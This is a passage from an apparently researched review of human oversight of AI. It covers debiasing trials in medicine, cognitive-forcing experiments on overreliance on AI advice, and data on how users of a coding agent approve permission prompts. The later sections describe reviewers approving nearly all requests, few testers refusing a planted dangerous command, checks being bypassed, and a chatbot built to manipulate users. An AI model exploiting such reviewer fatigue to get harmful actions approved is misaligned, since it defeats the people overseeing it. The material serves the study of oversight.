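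The experiment is a better test of the prompt than of deliberation, because most residents evidently didn't work through the evidence again, even though the message told them to. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and only 17 seconds the second time. A dialog box that asks a reviewer to think again before approving an agent's action could easily have the same result.

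### Teaching clinicians about their biases

Croskerry's approach is more demanding than a general instruction to be careful, since it teaches people what to look for. Sherbino, Yip and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, gave this kind of training to 56 senior medical students and tested them on six cases. Forty-seven took the test immediately and nine two weeks later. The students applied the strategies poorly and retained little, but the study had no adequate control group.

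A larger trial, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014), compared 145 students who attended a 90-minute seminar with 46 who were given the same time for private study. The seminar covered search satisficing and availability bias, which here meant settling on a common diagnosis when the right one was uncommon. Students practised on cases, received group feedback and discussed how each bias could arise elsewhere. More than three weeks later, six cases in their end-of-rotation exam tested whether they had learned to avoid the two biases. Two of these cases could mislead students into reporting a second problem that wasn't there.

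| | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The students also seem to have been unable to tell which cases called for a search, since the table shows that both groups reported a second problem at least as often when there was none as they looked for one when there was. This suggests that reluctance to search was not their main difficulty.

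Pelaccia and colleagues describe the trial as randomized, but the first eight groups of students to pass through the department got the training and the next three did not. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that medical students may have little fast thinking to override, because novices already work through cases step by step. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more.

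*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a successful randomized trial with practising mental health professionals. Those who learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes than others on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The cases were designed to provoke those errors, and the training concerned a single condition, which may have made it easier to apply.

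Clinicians also need to recognize a bias before they can counter it. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which doctors with a special interest in diagnostic error tried to identify the biases in case histories, and agreed no more than chance would predict. They found twice as many biases when the last sentence of the history revealed that the diagnosis was wrong as when it revealed that the diagnosis was right. This casts doubt on reviews that blame most past errors on bias, since the reviewers knew how each case had ended. It is also a problem for Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, because specialists struggled to spot biases even in written accounts of other people's reasoning.

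### Changing the task

With a checklist, people don't have to remember the strategy. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW in a randomized trial. After each of ten cases, participants had to complete the checklist on screen before continuing. The questions were whether they were sure, what they should look at again or might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Such a checklist is much closer to a forcing function in an AI interface than a seminar is.

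People who used the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, while those who didn't solved 3.1. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants but ended up with 37 in each group, because about three-quarters of the people they recruited dropped out or gave unusable answers. They had hoped for a gain of ten percentage points, or one more case out of ten. Despite the small sample, the trial excludes a gain that large, at least among the people who finished, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer cases to 0.45 more.

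The checklist didn't make people significantly slower either, so they may have clicked through it. But in separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases, most of them with the checklist. They liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought the participants' plans for the patient became safer even when the diagnosis was still wrong. Considering the worst case might well make plans safer, but the randomized trial didn't measure that.

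Other changes to the task have done better. In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of attempts to improve the reasoning of doctors and medical trainees. Many found some benefit, and forcing strategies improved both accuracy and people's judgments of how confident to be. The most consistent results came from five studies of guided reflection. But the studies measured success in different ways, and few included experienced doctors.

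Guided reflection, also called deliberate reflection, gives people specific work to do. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes most of the procedure, which generally runs as follows:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any findings you would expect but don't see.
3. Name other possible diagnoses and do the same for each.
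4. Rank the possibilities and choose one.

In one experiment, researchers misled medical residents by first showing them cases that looked like later ones but had different diagnoses. The residents' accuracy improved when they returned to the later cases and followed a reflection procedure that made them look for evidence against their first answer. A general request to reconsider doesn't make people do this.

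Guided reflection doesn't always improve diagnostic accuracy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four cases from first impressions or to complete a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

| | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis named at any point |
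|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Reflection led many students to think of the right diagnosis, but they often failed to choose it. Slow thinking can therefore bring the right answer to mind without enabling someone to recognize it. Of the 70 changes students made between right and wrong diagnoses, 30 corrected a mistake and 40 introduced one. Chance could easily produce that split, so the trial doesn't show that reflection does harm. Asking for six alternatives worked no better than asking for two, and students asked for six named only about three.

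### Missing knowledge as a rival explanation

Geoffrey Norman, who worked on both of Sherbino's trials, has long argued that most diagnostic errors happen because the doctor doesn't know enough. Pelaccia and colleagues, who include Norman and Sherbino, accept that doctors use both fast and slow thinking, but say that both depend on the same store of knowledge and that either can go wrong. In their account, experts do better because they have seen thousands of patients, which gives them better first ideas and more to reason with afterwards.

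The bias explanation and the knowledge explanation lead to different remedies, which one experiment compared. Some participants used a checklist of questions about their own thinking, such as whether they had considered the flaws of heuristics. Others used a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy.

Knowledge may also explain why reflection helps some people and not others. In one study, reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases but not on simple ones, which they could already solve. Medical students improved on simple cases but not on complex ones, presumably because they didn't know enough for reflection to help. If so, the students in the 2018 trial could list the right diagnosis but didn't know enough to recognize it as the best fit.

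Pelaccia and colleagues therefore recommend better practice: giving trainees varied cases with immediate feedback, and mixing different diagnoses so that trainees learn to tell them apart. In one study, students who learned to read electrocardiograms through mixed practice were about 50% more accurate on a new test.

The knowledge-gap argument has weaknesses. The McMaster researchers who favour it also ran many of the experiments that count against the bias explanation, often with novices, who have the most to learn. O'Sullivan and Schofield object that doctors at every level made mistakes on their cases, which needed no advanced knowledge. But one of those cases depended on base rates, and 73 of the 74 participants got it wrong, which could easily reflect a gap in statistical knowledge. The two explanations are also compatible, since a doctor can know that some patients have two injuries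 and still stop looking after finding one.

The knowledge explanation is more convincing about remedies than about causes. Whatever share of errors comes from bias, people have done better with help on the specific case than with advice about their own thinking. By analogy, a reviewer of AI-written code should benefit more from a list of common failures in such code than from a reminder about automation bias.

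### Games and semester-long courses

Training about biases has a better record outside medicine. In the 2015 paper *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported medium to large effects from a single session with a computer game or an instructional video. Some of the improvement remained up to three months later. Earlier training had mostly disappointed researchers, so many had turned to the two other approaches the paper describes, changing incentives and changing how choices are presented and made.

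In one of the games, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. The story repeatedly tempts the player to make biased decisions. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and the player receives feedback on each decision and then solves practice problems. A session takes 80 to 100 minutes, about as long as Sherbino's seminar, but the feedback is specific to each player.

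The most important test of the game, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), examined whether people would use the training when nothing reminded them of it. Graduate students at a French business school played the game and separately worked on a case in one of their courses, without being told the two were connected. In the case, which was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. A graph of engine failures made the effect of temperature look unclear. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

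Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The original article, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describes this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's abstract gives 19%, which is consistent with the two percentages. Students' written reasons suggest that the training worked by making them less inclined to look only for evidence that supported racing.

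Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, grades and admission test scores did not predict who made the right choice. Teaching people to look for evidence against the option they favoured seems to have helped, while a general tendency to question first answers did not.

The study's main weakness is that students chose their own training dates. More careful students might have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they adjusted for those scores and for grades. It was also larger among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case (48% against 73%). These students had chosen similar dates, so differences in diligence are a less likely explanation.

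The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained at least 43 days before the case, 63% chose to race. That rate was not significantly higher than among students trained more recently, or significantly lower than among untrained students. The study measured only one decision, and most trained students still got it wrong.

A much longer course produced much larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules, such as ignoring money that can't be recovered and not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. Students first accepted each rule in an easy case, then spent the rest of the semester learning to recognize it in harder ones, with different kinds of problems mixed together.

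Trained students improved on four of the five rules, with effect sizes between 0.91 and 2.01. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, which few students committed even before the course. On the sunk-cost problem, their rating of a bad argument fell from 5.4 out of 7 before the course to 1.4 after it, while the comparison group's rating stayed at about 5.5. They rated two reasonable arguments about as highly as before, so they hadn't become more sceptical of everything. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who rejects good work along with bad is not much use.

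Sixteen months later, the trained students still did better on new questions. But only 28 of them took the final test, and it used the same format as the earlier ones, with a single question for each rule. Students had also chosen their own classes, and one of the researchers led the training. The results show that people can learn such rules and keep them for more than a year, but not how often the students applied them in daily life.

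### Retention and transfer

The average effect across many trials is much smaller than Bishop's. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced biases by an average of 0.26 on a scale equivalent to *d* (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than an untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and selective publication may have inflated the average. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), training on several biases at once helped most.

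Most of these trials measured performance on tasks like those in the training. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for evidence that the benefits last at least two weeks or carry over to realistic decisions in a different setting. They found 12 studies of retention, 11 of which used games or videos. In most, the games still worked at the later test and worked better than the videos. In several, a video had no effect on confirmation bias. Only one of the 12 tested real transfer, and it found some. Korteling and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

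That gap affects the training that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, which teaches reviewers to read AI output sceptically. A reviewer who does well in the exercise may do less well on a busy afternoon, and an organisation can find out only by testing reviewers during ordinary work.

### Training the first answer

Most debiasing aims to make people stop and correct themselves. Kahneman saw little alternative, writing in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that System 1 "is not readily educable". But Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and others have found that briefly explaining how to solve some types of reasoning problem improves people's first, intuitive answers, which they measure with a two-response test.

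*Adieu Bias* reports such an experiment with French speakers. Immediately after the training, most participants gave the right answer at the first stage, so they had no error to correct. This fits De Neys's account of competing intuitions and the argument that knowledge drives both fast and slow thinking.

Such training doesn't rely on a person noticing a doubtful case or responding to a prompt, but the trainer must know the type of error in advance. An organisation could use it to teach reviewers about mistakes that an AI system makes repeatedly, such as citing sources that don't exist. It would help less with a new kind of mistake, for which reviewers would have no trained intuition.

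## Controlled experiments with people checking AI advice

Planting errors in AI advice is the most direct way to test whether an outside prompt makes people think slowly about it. Researchers give all participants a mixture of right and wrong answers, add a cognitive forcing function for some participants, and compare the two groups' decisions. In the study that started this line of work, forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve decisions overall. Later experiments have had mixed results, and none shows that a prompt changed the kind of thinking people did.

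### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) started from dual-process theory in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people usually form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of weighing each suggestion on its merits, and that an explanation can strengthen this impression even if nobody reads it closely. If so, an interface has to make people engage with the explanation before they accept the answer.

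Their 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time for the ingredient to remove and about 1% of the time for both. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained few carbohydrates anyway.

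There were six conditions, three of them with a forcing function:

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions at once, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The suggestions and explanation only if they clicked a button |
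| Update (forcing) | The suggestions and explanation only after making their own decision, which they could then change |
| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds |

Each participant worked through two blocks of meals under different conditions. Each block had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong about three of them. The results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, were as follows.

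| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Buçinca and her colleagues don't report separate averages for correct advice, so the last row is a rough estimate calculated from the other rows. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the 56% in the first row equals 0.25 × 8% plus 0.75 times the average for correct advice, which makes that average about 72%.

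Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong (*d* = 0.66) and reduced overreliance (*d* = 0.36). But people with no AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. It also seems to have made people slightly less accurate when the advice was right. Since right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, that small loss offset most of the gain. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, forcing did not improve decisions overall.

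The effect was also weaker on the whole task. When the AI was wrong, people made both choices correctly 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with AI but no forcing, and 18% with no AI. On this stricter measure, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

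### Who benefited and who objected

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed advice at once (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). On average, they rated the forcing designs only slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system, and those differences could easily be chance. The evidence that people dislike effective designs comes mainly from a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they trusted and liked least.

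That could limit the use of forcing outside experiments. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one researcher's view that professionals in medicine or law may put up with systems that demand mental effort, but consumers usually abandon them.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. Among those who enjoyed it more, the share who made both choices correctly despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, but that increase was not statistically significant. They concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups.

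This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. On the first choice alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers also analyzed each group separately, and finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. People who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about the same.

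### Rejecting more advice and judging it better

The meal experiment shows that overreliance can fall without decisions improving. Decisions can even get worse. In a hypothetical example, 80 of an AI's 100 answers are right, and a user accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After the designer adds a forcing function, the user accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the user always errs after rejecting a right answer and decides correctly half the time after rejecting a wrong one, correct decisions fall from 79 to 74.

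| | Before forcing | After forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected (errors) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted (errors) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected and repaired | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected but not repaired (errors) | 3 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions** | **79** | **74** |

The user accepts six fewer wrong answers but corrects only three of them, and loses eight right answers. Even if the user corrected every wrong answer they rejected, correct decisions would still fall from 82 to 80.

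Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates two changes that can each reduce overreliance. In this model, each AI answer causes some doubt, wrong answers cause more on average, and the user rejects any answer whose doubt exceeds a threshold. The user can get better at telling right from wrong, which widens the gap in average doubt between right and wrong answers, or can lower the threshold and reject more answers of both kinds. If doubt follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, the gap is 1.12 standard deviations before forcing and 1.29 afterwards. So the user in the example judges slightly better, but has also become much more suspicious of an AI that is usually right.

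The table separates the two changes. In the last three rows, overreliance falls by exactly the same amount.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forcing | 95% | 70% | 79 |
| More suspicious, no better at judging | 81% | 40% | 71 |
| After forcing, as in the example | 85% | 40% | 74 |
| Better at judging, just as willing to accept right answers | 95% | 40% | 82 |

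An experimenter who reports only overreliance can't tell these users apart. The effect of forcing also depends on how often the AI is right. With the acceptance rates in the example, forcing doesn't change the number of correct decisions if 60 of the AI's 100 answers are right, and increases it if fewer are. If 95 are right, forcing reduces correct decisions from 91 to 82.

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally bad, but in oversight they often aren't. Rejecting a safe command may waste a few minutes, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database. In the example, forcing becomes worthwhile once accepting a wrong answer is about twice as bad as any other error. A designer therefore needs to know the acceptance rates and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

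Real reviewers may also be able to admit that they can't tell and ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### Anchoring and the cost of checking

Buçinca and her colleagues believe that forcing works by making people think analytically. Anchoring is a simpler explanation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that all three forcing functions Buçinca's team tested withhold the AI's recommendation at first. Someone who has already settled on the rice as the main source of carbohydrates is less likely to be drawn to the AI's suggestion of carrots, even if they chose the rice on a hunch. In the on-demand condition, anyone who never clicked the button to see the AI's advice couldn't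 follow it when it was bad.

Another experiment shows that the form of the advice can matter even when the interface doesn't make people stop and think. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The experimenters randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. When a biased AI attached a descriptive flag to a call instead of recommending an action, people's decisions stayed unbiased. The flag gave them no recommended decision to anchor on.

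Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. A simple version is that checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *V* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check will then lead to the correct answer, *V* is the value of being correct and *C* is the cost of the check. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check repairs half of its errors, checking pays only if it costs less than a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. The formula assumes that a check never leads someone to reject right advice, so it flatters checking.

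On this account, forcing reduces the extra time and effort needed to check the AI's advice. Once people have made their own decision, they need only compare it with the AI's. If they have to wait 30 seconds anyway, they lose little by studying the photograph. The benefit of extra care in the meal experiment was small, because only the best performer in each of three batches earned a $3 bonus.

The effort-and-benefit explanation conflicts less with dual-process theory than the anchoring explanation does, since the default-interventionist account also holds that people avoid effortful thinking. But the effort explanation works equally well if there is only one kind of thinking. It also leads to different designs, because it implies that making advice easier to check, or giving reviewers more to lose from mistakes, should work as well as interrupting them.

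The meal experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would have some people guess instantly before they see the advice, and give others the advice at once with plenty of time to study it. Anchoring would be the better explanation if the guess alone reduced overreliance, and deliberation would be if the extra time did.

### Partial explanations

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried to make people think by leaving out part of the explanation for a suggested solution. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

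Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people think harder when they have to fill in the gaps themselves, partial explanations should have reduced it more. The effort account is consistent with the result, because a full explanation of a route or a grammatical correction plausibly makes the answer easier to check than a partial one, which leaves more of the work to the user. Anchoring can't explain the difference, because everyone saw a suggested solution.

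In the meal experiment, by contrast, showing explanations immediately left people very vulnerable to wrong advice. Those explanations gave figures for replacing the ingredient the AI had chosen. People had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph themselves to discover that it had missed a more important ingredient. An explanation seems to help when it exposes the error, which also fits the unimodel's prediction that people use good evidence when it is easy to read.

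### Reviewing AI-written plans

Most of this research concerns single answers, but people who supervise AI agents often have to judge plans with several steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on 214 people who reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Each plan came with a draft based on it. The researchers planted errors in three of the five plans. One had a wrong step, one was missing a step, and one had some irrelevant steps.

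Participants first read the plan and draft and rated how ready the work was to use. They then completed one of four procedures:

- **Assumptions.** They chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed when it included that step, either from multiple-choice options or in their own words.
- **What if.** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
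- **Both.** They did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.
- **None.** They clicked a button to proceed.

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for any mention of the planted error.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions exercise and highest with the what-if exercise, a significant difference. Neither exercise differed significantly from clicking the button, either in overreliance or in accuracy across all five tasks. Ghosh and her colleagues describe the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their comparisons show only that it was better than another forcing function. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than either exercise alone.

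A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It associates the assumptions exercise with lower accuracy than no exercise, although raw accuracy was higher with the exercise. It also makes plans with errors look easier to judge than plans without them, again the reverse of the raw results. Someone may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the adjusted result would favor the assumptions exercise, but the analysis needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

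This experiment is more informative about anchoring than the meal experiment because everyone had seen the AI's work and given a first opinion before the exercise began. The exercise therefore could not protect them from anchoring. It showed no clear benefit over no exercise, as an anchoring account would predict. This is weak evidence, though, because the groups had only 45 to 60 people each, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

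The assumptions exercise may have worked better than the other for several reasons. Participants found it less mentally demanding than doing both exercises, which fits the effort account. It also gave them information, because an AI model had written a plausible assumption and a false alternative for each step. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant used the exercise to trace a vague unease to a particular step, where the AI seemed to assume access to information that the task didn't provide. This resembles the medical finding that help with the specific case works better than advice about one's own thinking.

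### System 3 and faulty chatbot answers

In these experiments, people received the advice with the task. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask for it. They propose adding a "System 3" to dual-process theory, meaning AI reasoning that takes place outside the brain but can support or replace a person's own. Using an AI strategically while continuing to think is cognitive offloading, whereas adopting its answer without scrutiny is what they call cognitive surrender.

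Three preregistered experiments used seven reasoning problems of the bat-and-ball type. A chatbot was available for most problems. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its faulty ones. Participants without access answered 46% of the problems correctly, compared with 71% for those with access when the chatbot was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those with access were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were faulty.

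Those results show that bad advice does harm, but the 80% figure exaggerates how much thinking people gave up, because the faulty advice always gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting. Someone who has already arrived at 10 cents has some reason to feel reassured when a chatbot gives the same answer. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot still raised average accuracy to about 51%, so consulting it was not foolish.

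In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, the deadline lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. A simple dual-process account would also predict that people accept advice uncritically more often under time pressure, but they followed faulty answers about as often with the deadline (72%) as without it (75%).

The third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging result for oversight. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

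| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its correct answers | 88% | 92% |
| Followed its faulty answers | 80% | 58% |

These people rejected more bad advice and also accepted more good advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by signal detection, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2 standard deviations. They still followed more than half of the faulty answers.

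Anchoring is a poor explanation, since both groups could get the same advice in the same way. The effort account predicts the result, because the bonus made correct answers more valuable. Shaw and Nave attribute the result to renewed System 2 thinking, which is also possible. On the one problem without the chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64%, so people seem to have worked harder on the problems in general. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. This matters for oversight because few reviewers learn within seconds whether an approval was a mistake.

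Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps distinguish surrender from following a rule of thumb, such as "the chatbot is usually right". If people were only following such a rule, learning of the chatbot's errors should weaken their trust. With feedback, people did accept far fewer faulty answers, as the rule-of-thumb explanation predicts. They still accepted some, but this is weak evidence of surrender because they had only a handful of problems to learn from. System 3 may be a useful label for the AI's part in a decision, but the results can be explained without adding it to psychological theory. A unimodel theorist could explain them with rules about when to trust a source.

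### Results against forcing

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example with flattery or by promoting a brand. Participants without any protection went along with 71.7% of the decisions it steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also forced participants to write a response, compliance did not differ detectably from the unprotected group. Two other groups received a briefing beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise, and neither showed a significant reduction.

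With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed small benefits, and it doesn't prove that the written response made the warning less effective. But it is evidence against the idea that more friction brings more protection. The successful warning gave people information about the manipulative message with almost no extra effort. It appeared alongside that message, so it can't have worked by letting people form a view before they saw the advice. The researchers hypothesize that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for scrutiny.

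The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people assign to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing worsens automation bias.

Failures like these make it unsafe to assume that a forcing function will work in a new interface, although they don't refute the meal result, because the tasks and prompts differ. All of these experiments were brief, so they can't show what happens once approval has become a habit at work.

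### Measuring a change in thinking

None of these experiments establishes that forcing moved people from fast to slow thinking, because the researchers mostly measured what people decided and inferred how they had thought. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, describe this as a general problem. They find no simple way to measure how deeply someone engages with AI advice, and propose developing a questionnaire.

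The indirect measures give little support to the claim of a switch. In the meal experiment, people rated the task as equally difficult with and without forcing (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), though we might expect extra analytical effort to make it feel harder. Ghosh and her colleagues asked people how much critical thinking each procedure had prompted and found no significant differences, even between the exercises and the plain button. People's written comments didn't match the intended kinds of thinking either. Signs of hypothesis testing were most common after the assumptions exercise, although the researchers had designed the what-if exercise to encourage it. Shaw and Nave classified people as surrendering if they followed a faulty answer, but this measure can't distinguish people who never thought about the answer from people who did and got it wrong.

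Physical measurements also have problems. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) discusses eye tracking, in which researchers record how unpredictably a person's gaze moves between parts of the screen. Complex eye movements may mean that the person is comparing evidence or that the interface is confusing. The paper recommends combining eye tracking with measurements of pupil size and brain activity.

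Even clear evidence of effort would not show how well people were thinking. Once people begin to deliberate, they may set aside their first answer and consider alternatives, as *Thinking Twice* (2026) notes. Or they may only look for reasons to keep it, as De Neys also warned.

Experimenters could borrow a memory task from reasoning research and ask people to hold a pattern of dots in mind while they use a forcing function. If the function works by getting people to deliberate, the memory task should remove much of its benefit. If it works because people commit to a first guess before seeing the advice, most of the benefit should survive. Designers would learn more about why forcing works from either result than from another measurement of overreliance. The experiment still wouldn't settle whether there are two kinds of thinking, because the unimodel also predicts that people with little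 attention to spare will fall back on easier rules.

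## Observations of human oversight in use

At work, people approve nearly all of an AI coding agent's requests, and clinicians dismiss most of the alerts their software shows them. The default-interventionist account attributes both patterns to slow thinking rarely intervening to change a fast answer. But too little time, lost skills or the rarity of real danger would produce the same behavior. Most records also show only what people clicked, not whether the click was a mistake.

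### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default for permission to run commands or change files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex. Anthropic has since replaced most of the prompts by default with an automated classifier.

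A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, which is more than real users do. Someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Without knowing how many requests were dangerous, nobody can tell from a 97% approval rate whether reviewers were careful.

The figure also covers only the prompts that users have left switched on. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by habit, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

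A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That is a poor result, but the testers were in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The decline over a session could reflect fatigue, or a reasonable inference that after 50 harmless prompts the next one will be harmless too. If the dangerous prompt didn't arrive at a random point, the decline could also arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which favored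 the classifier it was about to make the default.

An earlier Anthropic usage study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approvals more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, a share that grows with experience. Users may have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. The figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

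### How developers decide what to check

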